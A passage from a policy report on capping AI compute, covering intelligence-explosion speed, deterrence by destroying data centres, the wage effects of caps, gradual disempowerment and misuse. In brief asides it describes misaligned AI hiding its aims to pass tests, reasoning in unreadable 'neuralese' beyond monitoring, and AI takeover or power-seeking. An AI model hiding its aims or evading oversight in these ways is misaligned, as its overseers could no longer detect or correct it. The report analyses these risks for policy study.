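Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a year might shrink to about a month by 2033. That matches the row for 3.5, and it would also match a factor of five if research compute had grown only about 35-fold.

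The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally because they apply an estimate for one tenfold increase to four in a row, and because some research takes time however many chips are available. If 5% of a year-long explosion, about 18 days, were spent waiting for experiments that more compute cannot shorten, the explosion would take 32 days with the 2033 stock and 19 days with the 2040 stock. That is still alarmingly fast, but most of the shortening would come from the first 100-fold rise in compute.

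Serving chips are also not ideal for every kind of research. Large training runs work best in one closely connected data centre, and serving chips can be spread over many sites because inference doesn't need them to be close together. But automated researchers are AI models, so serving chips could run them without conversion.

Banned algorithms could also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and the participating governments would ban those they considered too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another might start one in secret, and therefore a reason to start first.

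How much this adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up could hardly increase the danger. But if the risk of extinction were 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could raise that risk a great deal.

Researchers still disagree about whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Some algorithms save a lot of compute only in large training runs, so part of the progress that developers credit to better ideas may come from having more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware, but expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their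 progress every few months. To the extent that algorithms depend on scale, a larger stock of chips would make an explosion easier.

### Destroying each other's data centres

Davidson raised this problem in comments on a draft of Plan A. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", a regime that the AI Futures Project wants countries to enter on purpose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Plan A goes further by proposing that data centres be placed and designed so that a rival can disable them.

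The United States would build its new data centres within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own within US reach, in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them coded messages. Kokotajlo expects staff would wreck their own chips before letting foreign troops seize them, so few people might die. Missile strikes on data centres near Washington would be far more likely to start a world war. Each country would keep its older chips out of the other's reach, so losing the new ones would return both to roughly their positions before the deal.

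The host countries might refuse the data centres. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are put there because Canada is a soft target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would want the money and the influence.

Davidson has three doubts about the scheme. First, if an explosion takes days, inspectors who need days to notice it will be too late. Second, a country could copy its model weights and new algorithms elsewhere just before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Third, millions of expert-level AI agents could help it look for weaknesses in the monitoring. In response, Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs continuously, so that rival companies and governments could spot a violation as it happened. That would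 work better than monthly inspections, but only if the logs were kept honestly.

The response must also be fast, because a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Banning that country's military from the area would help. A third major power would complicate matters, because some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not of the United States. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy them.

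Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually punish a violation by destroying its rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a government from carrying out the punishment, since it would lose its own data centres too. China would also fall further behind the United States. In the 2040 scenario, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if both countries lost their new chips.

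Destroying the data centres would not be enough either, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon replace them. A rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and with them most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to remove US export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying the economy would be far greater.

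Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge but regards this as an advantage, because no government would then destroy data centres over a tariff. He argues that a government would accept the cost if it feared that a rival was about to disempower it, and that hesitation would suggest the danger was not so great. This reply assumes that governments can judge the danger correctly, yet Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, adds that the plan describes the stalemate in detail but lacks procedures for making decisions.

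Growth in deployment makes this third doubt more serious. The more a country's work depends on running AI models, the more it loses by shutting them down, so the threat becomes less credible as the overhang becomes more dangerous. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

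### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson leans towards a deal that does the opposite of Plan A: governments would ban new chips and factories and let software improve slowly. If the deal failed, the countries would need time to build more chips before they could race at full speed.

The main drawback of a hardware freeze is that it could discourage developers from using larger models, which may be safer than cleverer ones. Today's models mostly reason in a readable chain of thought. More efficient designs might reason in "neuralese", long strings of internal numbers that people cannot follow. With plenty of chips, a developer could keep the readable design even if it needed ten times as much compute. Under a hardware freeze, the developer's AI systems would do only a tenth as much work if it kept that design. Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI cause more of the danger than larger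 versions of familiar ones, because the methods that keep current systems under control can fail on new kinds.

Software also spreads more easily than chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 1% of the compute useful for AI progress lies outside large data centres, and better algorithms would make that share more powerful. Davidson would respond by tightening security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware. A reader objects in a reply on Forethought's newsletter that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern, since someone might discover a way for AI to learn from far less data.

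The disagreement is partly about which choice is easier to undo. Kokotajlo argues that governments can destroy a data centre, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Davidson replies that governments probably would not destroy one, because the chips would be too valuable. A government that began with a freeze could add chips later if it needed them. Davidson has the better argument here, unless governments can show early on that they would destroy data centres. Their views are still close. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a ban on new data centres with slower software progress would be "a very reasonable alternative", and Davidson remains unsure which plan is safer.

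### How much speed matters

The dry-tinder argument assumes that a faster explosion is much more dangerous. But the danger also depends on how well people understand alignment (how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend) when the explosion begins. A pause gives researchers time to learn. If the deal lasted from 2030 to 2033 and then failed, they would have had three years to prepare for a two-week explosion, instead of facing a year-long explosion with no preparation. People and AI systems might also choose to go more slowly than their chips allowed.

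However, extra years before the explosion only partly substitute for time during it, because the systems that most need study would not exist until it was under way. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. A misaligned system might also hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so quick tests could miss the problem. An explosion lasting two weeks would leave almost no time for pauses, restarts or longer tests, particularly if rivals were racing.

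Researchers could also use a larger chip stock to run AI systems that work on alignment and monitor other systems, which counts against the argument. Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on how much researchers learn during the pause and how likely the deal is to fail.

### Capping use or capping chips

Among the three ways deployment can weaken a training limit, the overhang gives the strongest reason to restrict more than training. It is also a stronger argument than the number of agents, because it applies even if every model in use is safe. The same problem would arise under MIRI's treaty, which doesn't cap the chips that members keep in monitored sites. If the world's chip stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year and the treaty failed after five years, there would be almost 400 times as much compute as when it began. By Davidson's formula, the resulting explosion would be about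 65 times faster.

But this supports capping the stock of chips rather than their use. If the deal collapsed, chips left idle by a cap on use would still be available, and their owner could move them to research without cutting off any customers. A cap on use would help only indirectly, by leading companies to buy fewer chips. Rules that shift compute from research to serving customers leave the same weakness. By the same formula, a company that went from using 20% of its chips for research to using all of them would speed up its progress about threefold.

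The cap would have to be tight to make much difference. If the chip stock grew fourfold a year for three years, an explosion at the end would run about 18 times faster than one at the start. If the stock doubled each year, it would run about four times faster, and only a freeze would prevent any speed-up. The value of limiting the speed-up depends on the chance that the agreement fails. If the agreement held, there would be no explosion to slow, and people would have lost the work that the extra chips could have done.

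## Slowing the automation of work

Extra chips would do some of the work that people are now paid to do, so a limit on chips might protect wages. Economic models support a version of this argument, but they also show that a limit would help some workers at the expense of others. The two main papers in favour of slower automation recommend taxes, or rules for particular industries, and neither proposes a cap on compute.

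### How compute sets wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and advancing science. As compute grows, AI eventually takes on a share of all such work. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output settles at

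Y = A × (Q + α₁H₁ + α₂H₂ + ...)

Q is now the compute of the whole economy, and each H is the number of workers with a given skill. The matching α is the compute needed to replace one of them in the hardest task they can do, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Output is therefore linear in compute and labour, and a worker adds as much as α units of compute would. In a competitive market the wage is

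W = A × α

People whose work AI already does would earn a wage equal to the cost of the compute needed to do it. No employer would pay more, because compute could do the job for less. An employer who paid less would lose the worker to a rival, who could hire them to free up compute for a better use.

A cap on compute raises the floor by stopping A from falling as far as it otherwise would. Users put compute to its most valuable uses first, so while the economy is still automating, each further unit adds less and A falls.

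Suppose an economy has 100 clerks and 100 engineers and needs both kinds of work. Its output is $120,000 × √(clerical work × engineering work). One unit of compute can replace a clerk, and nine units can replace an engineer.

| Units of compute | Clerk's wage | Engineer's wage | All wages | Income from compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $12 million | 0 | $12 million |
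| 300 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $15 million | $9 million | $24 million |
| 800 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $20 million | $16 million | $36 million |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $20 million | $180 million | $200 million |

Up to 800 units of compute, AI does only clerical work. Clerks' wages fall because they compete with AI, and engineers' wages rise because they have more clerical work to build on. Beyond 800 units, AI does engineering too, A stays at $20,000, and wages stop changing, while output grows in step with compute.

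Capping compute at 300 units when it would otherwise have reached 800 would raise a clerk's wage by half, but it would cut an engineer's wage by a third and total wages by a quarter. A cap above 800 would not raise wages and would only reduce chip owners' income.

The fall in total wages reflects a general result. Restrepo proves that, in this model, total wages never fall as compute grows. The market pays every unit of compute what the last unit adds to output, but earlier units added more, and the difference goes to workers. Labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero, from 56% at 800 units of compute to 10% at 9,000. Most people would then depend on owning compute or on payments from its owners.

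More efficient software would also gradually remove the protection. If efficiency tripled in a year, 300 units of compute would do the work of 900, and the clerks would be back at $20,000 even with the cap still in force.

### Adding a serving limit to a training ban

A training ban affects wages differently, because it keeps AI from learning new kinds of work. If AI could never do engineering, then with 9,900 units of compute an engineer would earn $600,000 and a clerk $6,000, and the clerk's wage would keep falling as compute grew. Adding a serving limit would stop the clerk's wage from falling further. But total wages with 9,900 units would be about $61 million, four times as much as with 300 units, so a tax on engineers could leave both groups better off than the limit would.

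Restrepo's result on total wages assumes that markets are competitive, everyone finds work at the going wage, and compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI, produce what they did before and earn their old wages, so the market must pay them at least that much in total. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone's workers would have to outbid AI companies for it, and the argument fails. A cap on compute could then raise total wages. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

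It may matter more than that. An H100 could run about 30 copies of the example model from earlier in this report. If each copy could replace a worker paid $30,000 a year, the chip would earn $900,000 a year, more than 20 times its purchase price. In Restrepo's model, it could keep earning that much because there is always equally productive work for new chips to do. In practice, investors would keep building data centres until power, land or something else ran short.

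A cap could also make automation less abrupt. When compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, and wages change smoothly. Affected workers' pay can drop suddenly if compute is plentiful, because each new ability spreads as soon as developers find it. Restrepo does not estimate the value of the smoother path, which would require a model in which workers find it hard to adjust.

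### Workers who cannot borrow

In the model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), workers lose income at once when a firm automates their occupation, and recover only part of it as they retrain and find other jobs. They want to borrow against their later earnings, but lenders will not lend them enough. A dollar in the first years is therefore worth far more to them than the market interest rate implies. Firms use the market rate when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly.

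The argument requires that the government cannot solve the borrowing problem directly. If it could give displaced workers enough money during the transition, it would have no reason to slow automation. The argument doesn't depend on any preference for equality.

The best policy in the model is a temporary tax on investment in automation. It starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. An earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), estimated a gain of 4%, so the result is sensitive to how the economists build the model.

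To give displaced workers the same benefit in cash, a government would need to pay them an average of about $20,000 each. Beraja and Zorzi note that this would cost orders of magnitude more than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade. They fitted the model to American wages since 1980, a period when machines took over routine jobs and displaced workers could move to other work. If AI could also do that other work, slowing automation would give workers more years of pay but would not leave them other jobs to move into.

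A compute cap poorly approximates this policy. The tax applies only to investment that displaces workers, while a cap also restricts AI that diagnoses illness or helps pupils with homework. The tax is also highest in the early years and then disappears, whereas the economic cost of a fixed cap rises each year as demand for compute grows.

### Waiting to learn about the risk

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason for delay. A new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to be dangerous, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to go back. The harms they have in mind include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so waiting has value. An industry should switch once

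gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if a disaster happens

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that a real danger becomes apparent, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck. In the paper's example these are 20%, 5% and one half, which multiply to 0.5% a year. The safest industry would lose all its future output if stuck, worth 50 years of current output at the example's discount rate, so its expected loss each year is a quarter of a year's output. At the start, even the safest industry should therefore wait unless the new technology is 25% more productive than the old one.

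Delay is useful because people become more confident that the technology is safe as years pass without a disaster. The probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 8% after 20 such years, and to 3% after 40. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, the paper's formula implies that the safest industry switches to it after about 18 years and the last one after about 40.

If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. In this model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a delay of a few years matters relatively little.

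These timetables are a weak guide to advanced AI. The model works only if growth stays below the 4% discount rate, which excludes the growth that Plan A predicts. It also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, limited trials would be better than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman give timetables but don't estimate how much delay would improve welfare.

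They prefer a tax that differs by industry. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low. A single tax for all industries slows adoption but cannot change which industries adopt first. That is a problem when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as AI-written disinformation might be for a social media company. A national cap on compute has the same weakness, because the compute goes to whoever pays most.

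### Jobs under Plan A

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A's policies as recommendations but their effects as predictions, so the scenario is also a forecast of how a growth cap would affect work. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the American economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, compared with nearly half today. According to a footnote to the scenario, quoted by a reader under the project's announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s.

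The cap slows automation in this scenario but doesn't prevent it, because each year's permits allow more machines to be added to those already at work. If the number of robots and chips would otherwise grow tenfold a year, it would reach 1,000 times its starting level in three years. If the cap limited growth to fourfold a year, this would take about five years, giving workers about two more years.

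For robots, the cap may be no slower than the current trend. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025 and that production is doubling every six months. That is fourfold growth a year, the same rate as the cap. If it continued, factories would have made about 87 million humanoids by the end of 2031, compared with the scenario's US cap of 80 million robots for 2032. Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base, so it may well not continue.

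Permits priced near $200,000 would still set a floor on pay for physical work. If a robot worked 8,000 hours a year for five years, the permit would add $5 to the cost of each hour. But investors in an economy growing by 85% a year would expect a similar return on their money. At that rate, holding a $200,000 permit would cost $170,000 a year in forgone returns, or about $21 per hour of robot work. The floor could therefore be below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 or well above it, depending mostly on interest rates.

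Plan A relies on the citizens' dividend from permit sales, rather than wages, to support people. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* notes that the permit system captures a large share of the surplus AI creates. If 60 million of the 80 million American robots in 2032 needed new permits, the sales would raise about $12 trillion, or $35,000 for each American. The sum grows with the economy. An episode of the podcast Buying Into the Singularity with Larsen and Dean describes a dividend of $1 million a year that reaches $10 million by 2040.

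The dividend undercuts one argument for the cap. Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation applies when governments cannot give displaced workers enough money, and under Plan A governments would have plenty of money. However, the dividend would arrive late for anyone who lost a job before permit sales began, and it would not replace any political influence people had through their work.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be far better if AI companies "automated miscellaneous other jobs first" and left their own until last. Plan A is meant to bring this about by restricting AI research while AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Keeping people in work is not one of its main aims. Kokotajlo expects people to be materially well off but finds the social effects hard to predict.

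A cap that starts in 2032 may also come too late to prevent the worst job losses. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that, without a deal, AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Such systems could probably do much other office work too, and companies would have three years to use them before the cap took effect. Large job losses before 2032 would probably lead some governments to impose their own emergency limits, which would complicate talks on a shared one. An earlier cap would help only if it restricted chips as well as robots, since AI can do office work without robots.

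### What has happened to jobs so far

Measured effects are much smaller so far. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites American research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) as evidence that employment has grown more slowly in recent years for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Slower growth does not show how many jobs AI eliminated. A young person who leaves programming to become an electrician lowers employment in an exposed occupation and may raise it in another, so a gap between occupations can open without a fall in total employment. The evidence is also consistent with employers keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners.

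Economists' forecasts, as Anthropic notes, run from modest growth to an economy that doubles in size while wages collapse.

The small effects so far do not rule out a rapid change later, because they come from AI that still cannot do most jobs from start to finish. But the American evidence does not fit well with the usual argument for slowing automation. The tax in Beraja and Zorzi's model helps people who lose an occupation they have worked in for years. If employers are hiring fewer beginners, the people losing out now are those who have not yet been hired, and in the model the tax leaves new generations slightly worse off.

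### Which uses a cap would price out

A binding cap raises the price of compute for everyone. Whether that saves jobs depends on how much each use is worth per unit of compute. At the human thinking speed that Epoch AI assumes, an agent would do an hour of work with 30,000 tokens. If that hour costs an employer $30, the employer would pay up to $1,000 per million tokens. If the work were a hard software task, the agent might need a million tokens, and the employer would pay at most $30 per million. An assistant that uses 10,000 tokens to save a worker ten minutes, worth $5, would be worth up to $500 per million.

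If a cap pushed the price to $100 per million tokens, it would save the programmer's job but leave the assistant and the automation of the routine worker's job in place. At $700, the assistant would no longer be worth paying for, but an employer could still replace the routine worker for $21 an hour. A tighter cap would therefore remove a tool that helps workers before it stopped the cheapest form of automation.

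This agrees with Restrepo's finding that AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute. A cap would delay automation most for long, difficult work, which usually pays well, and least for the simple tasks that employers often give to beginners. Beginners in exposed occupations are the group whose employment has grown more slowly in the United States. A cap would help routine workers only by raising the floor under their wages, and employers would still replace them where the minimum wage is already above that floor.

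The caps now under discussion might not raise the price of AI at all for some years. Plan A's US cap for 2032 is far above the world chip stock that Dean forecast for the end of 2027. A cap tight enough to affect jobs today would have to be far lower, and it would raise costs for every hospital, school and small business that uses AI. Governments could exempt uses that help workers, but regulators would then have to distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. The same model often does both, and an employer whose staff each get twice as much done may hire fewer of them.

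## Keeping human influence over the economy and the state

People who lose paid work may lose influence as well as wages. Employers and governments look after people partly because they need them, and someone who lives on a dividend has less to bargain with than someone who can go on strike. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future in this way.

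### Why institutions serve people

People control large institutions partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly consents to be governed. Jan Kulveit summarises the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, writing that civilisation serves human interests mainly because "humans are extremely useful to various social systems".

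AI could remove that dependence one step at a time. A company that keeps its staff loses business to a rival that replaces them. A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, and staffs its offices and police with AI, can ignore a general strike. Until now, a group whose ideas made its members unable to work would decline, but that check on culture disappears once AI does the work.

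Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on media that present it as progress. A government that relies on their taxes has reason to agree, and voters who have come to admire automation are less likely to object. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence and be unable in practice to regain it. This could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, unlike Karnofsky's takeover by many copies, in which the systems rebel or seek power.

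David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings kept their titles but became figureheads. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the same thing might happen to voters. Each time a government bypasses human judgement, its institutions lose some of their ability to exercise it. People could eventually still have the vote but lack the expertise and standing to challenge what AI systems decide.

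### Owners of capital and everyone else

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson disputes the economic step of the gradual disempowerment argument. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. Rich people would still decide which cultural products succeed, because they would be the ones paying for them.

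On this view, most people might lose influence, but company owners and senior officials would keep theirs. Davidson therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a route to two familiar dangers: a few people holding extreme power, and AI systems with bad aims. He guesses that either is ten times more likely than a future in which developers solve alignment but everyone still loses power. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human officials are often selfish or incompetent.

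Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes work only as long as a state enforces them, so people who live on capital depend more on the state. His example is HM Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the King's name, though the King has almost no say in how the government spends the money. He also expects an AI system built for an institution to serve the institution's interests over those of the people nominally in charge. On culture, he pointed out that people with almost no money run anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks.

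Another co-author of the paper argued that owners might give up control knowingly. An owner could accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Davidson answered that this still involves misaligned AI, because an owner with aligned AI could hand control to a system that represented their interests.

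A commenter objected to the comparison with kings. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way after seeing what happened to those who resisted. That history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a slow loss of relevance.

A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted.

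Davidson's objection is strong for the few people who own a lot of capital. It gives little reassurance to people who live on wages, who he agrees could lose most of their influence. A serving limit should therefore be judged by what it would do for wage earners, whether or not capital owners eventually lose power too.

### What a serving limit would change

A limit on compute would reduce the share of work that AI can take over. In the earlier example of clerks and engineers, capping compute at 800 units instead of letting it reach 9,000 would not have raised anyone's wage. But under the cap, a government that taxed all income at the same rate would have collected more than half its revenue from workers, instead of a tenth. A cap could therefore protect people's political leverage even if it didn't raise their pay.

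Better software would erode this protection too. If efficiency tripled each year under the same cap, workers' share of income would fall to 29% after one year and 12% after two.

A limit could also weaken the competitive pressure to replace people with AI. Companies and countries replace people partly because they fear their rivals will do it first. A shared cap would restrict all of them at once, so an employer that kept its staff would face less of a disadvantage.

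People would also have longer to adapt. Davidson expects societies to understand gradual disempowerment much better once it starts and to respond then, with AI's help. David Krueger, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, argues in *Stop AI Now* that stopping becomes harder every day, as AI companies get richer, more chips are built and society comes to rely on AI. If Krueger is right, a limit imposed early would do more than the same limit imposed later. But the extra time could be short. In the earlier example, capping growth at fourfold a year instead of tenfold delayed a thousandfold expansion by only about two years.

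### The paper's remedies and who has proposed a limit

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the economy and of public decision-making AI has taken over, but they do not propose a limit on compute. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and keep them involved in important sectors. They also suggest stronger democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. They warn that restricting AI's role would sacrifice economic value and give companies and countries a reason to evade the restrictions, so governments would have to coordinate.

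Hardly anyone has argued for a serving limit on these grounds. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) comes closest. It names gradual disempowerment as one way AI could lead to extinction and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. Such a ban would still let companies replace people with the models they already have. Krueger's later proposal in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* would end most deployment, but Krueger justifies it by the dangers of terrorism, mass surveillance and war.

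*Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with a similar diagnosis, recommends nearly the opposite of rationing. It proposes giving ordinary people AI, first as a tool that makes them more capable and later as systems aligned to each user. It also proposes making institutions more democratic so that they stay tied to people's needs.

### Which decisions people hand over

The amount of compute that AI uses is a poor measure of its power. Suppose a legislature considers 10,000 bills a year, and AI uses 10 million tokens to draft and analyse each one. With the example model from earlier sections, this takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP a year, which three H100s could supply at 30% utilisation, ignoring memory limits. AI running on these three chips could shape every law in the country, even though the chips could run only about 90 ordinary copies, too few to matter to a national job market.

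Even MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep five times that many chips outside a monitored site. So a serving limit could slow the replacement of millions of workers without stopping AI from writing laws, setting interest rates and choosing military targets.

Aguirre's proposal includes a separate principle that fits this problem better. Keep the Future Human recommends that people stay centrally involved in what an AI system does and not delegate key decisions to it, and that any autonomous system come with guarantees limiting what it can do. A law could apply this principle to particular decisions, such as criminal sentences, regardless of how much compute the AI used. Such a law would address delegation directly, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on the number of chips, because an official can sign an AI's recommendation without reading it.

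### Who would get scarce compute

A limit could also concentrate the power it is meant to spread. If a cap makes compute scarce, the compute goes to whoever can pay most. For example, a developer who wants to build on a park and a local resident might both want AI to study the planning documents, which would take a million tokens each. The developer has $10 million at stake and would pay $100 for the tokens, while the resident might pay $20. If the cap pushes the price to $100, only the developer would still buy them.

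The same would happen in tax disputes, lawsuits and election campaigns. Governments would probably also reserve compute for their armies and security services before rationing the rest. People would then have less AI help than the companies and officials they face.

This complicates the paper's idea of AI delegates, which run on deployment compute. The 10 million H100-equivalents in the earlier example could run 300 million copies, just under one per American. If every American used a delegate for an hour a day, spread evenly over the day, they would need only about 5% of the chips. Even a fairly tight cap would therefore leave enough compute for delegates, but a market would not necessarily provide them. A government could reserve that 5% for the public's delegates.

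*Plan A* warns that without a deal, a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. It proposes publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. These measures would spread power, but they are separate from the cap on production. Similarly, *Keep the Future Human* says its hardware limits are compatible with decentralised or public AI, which means the limits would allow such AI but would not necessarily bring it about.

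Whoever sets the limit would also gain power. A government that issues permits could delay those of a hostile newspaper or a rival party's donors. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with Krueger, describes limits on chips as more troubling once one considers what enforcement would involve. Dividing permits between countries raises a similar problem. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the division will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious split for everyone to settle on.

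### Auctions and equal shares

Advocates can reply that governments could auction the scarce permits and share the money with everyone. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) supports part of this reply. In its model, a basic income is easier to fund when a few companies control most advanced AI, because they earn large profits that a government can tax. Fierce competition shrinks those profits. A cap might also make a basic income easier to fund if it kept the price of AI high.

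The revenue from an auction would depend on how many permits were new. If owners of existing chips did not have to buy permits, fourfold growth would mean auctioning permits for three-quarters of the following year's stock. A cap that let the stock double would mean auctioning permits for half of it, and a freeze would leave none to auction. Owners of existing chips would then keep the whole benefit of scarcity unless governments taxed it.

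Money from permit sales would not restore the influence people had through work. By the earlier estimate, permit sales under Plan A could raise $12 trillion in 2032, more than twice what the US federal government now collects each year. A government with that income would hardly need to tax wages. Permit revenue would therefore weaken one of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for states to serve their citizens, much as oil revenue can.

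Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* sets out the argument that a basic income rests on a "fragile equilibrium". Industrialisation made it worthwhile for elites to have literate workers living close together in cities, where they could organise strikes and demand the vote. Once workers' labour has little value, the state may stop supporting them, or companies may stop obeying the state. In reply to Davidson, Duvenaud made the related point that a worker who loses their savings can live on wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

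Equal shares of the permits might give people more leverage than cash would. Plan A's US cap for 2032 is about 15 H100-equivalents per American. If citizens leased their shares to companies for a year at a time, they could refuse to renew, which would work somewhat like a strike. Epoch AI discusses a stronger version, in which people would own capital and have kill switches for some of the robots. In both cases people would have to act together, because one person's refusal would change little. They would also need the government to enforce their rights against the companies, and its own officials to obey.

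People in other countries would have even less protection. According to a comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, Plan A pays them a smaller dividend than it pays Americans because its authors thought this more plausible. People in other countries also could not vote in the countries that controlled most of the chips.

### When only 8% of people have jobs

In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, despite the cap on growth. That alone does not meet the paper's definition of disempowerment, which concerns influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it more exactly as people having lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of ever getting it back. Depending on AI is not enough to meet this definition, since people have always delegated work. The dependence becomes dangerous when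 people can no longer change the arrangement.

The cap would still not have preserved the dependence on people that the argument starts from. About five in six of today's workers would have no job, and the state would no longer need most people's labour or income tax. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's AI in the mid-2030s as better, cheaper and faster than top human experts, so institutions would have little need for human judgement either. By slowing growth, the cap would have delayed this by some years.

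Whether the 92% without jobs were disempowered would then depend on their explicit controls. They would still have influence if voters could elect a government that lowered the cap or took permits away from a company, and if officials and AI systems carried out that government's orders. They would have lost that influence under the same cap, even while still receiving the dividend, if officials could ignore an election without losing revenue, staff or police support.

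## Limiting misuse at scale

A limit on deployment compute might leave less computing power for people who use AI to run scams, spread propaganda or break into computers. How much this would help depends on how many attempts the harm takes. Fraud, mass phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), propaganda and surveillance do damage roughly in proportion to their volume, whereas a biological weapon or a break-in at one critical network has to succeed only once. A limit that raised the price of compute could make mass fraud unprofitable, but someone who wanted help with a single weapon could pay more.

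### What a higher price would stop

A fraudster profits from one more attempt as long as

p × g > t × c

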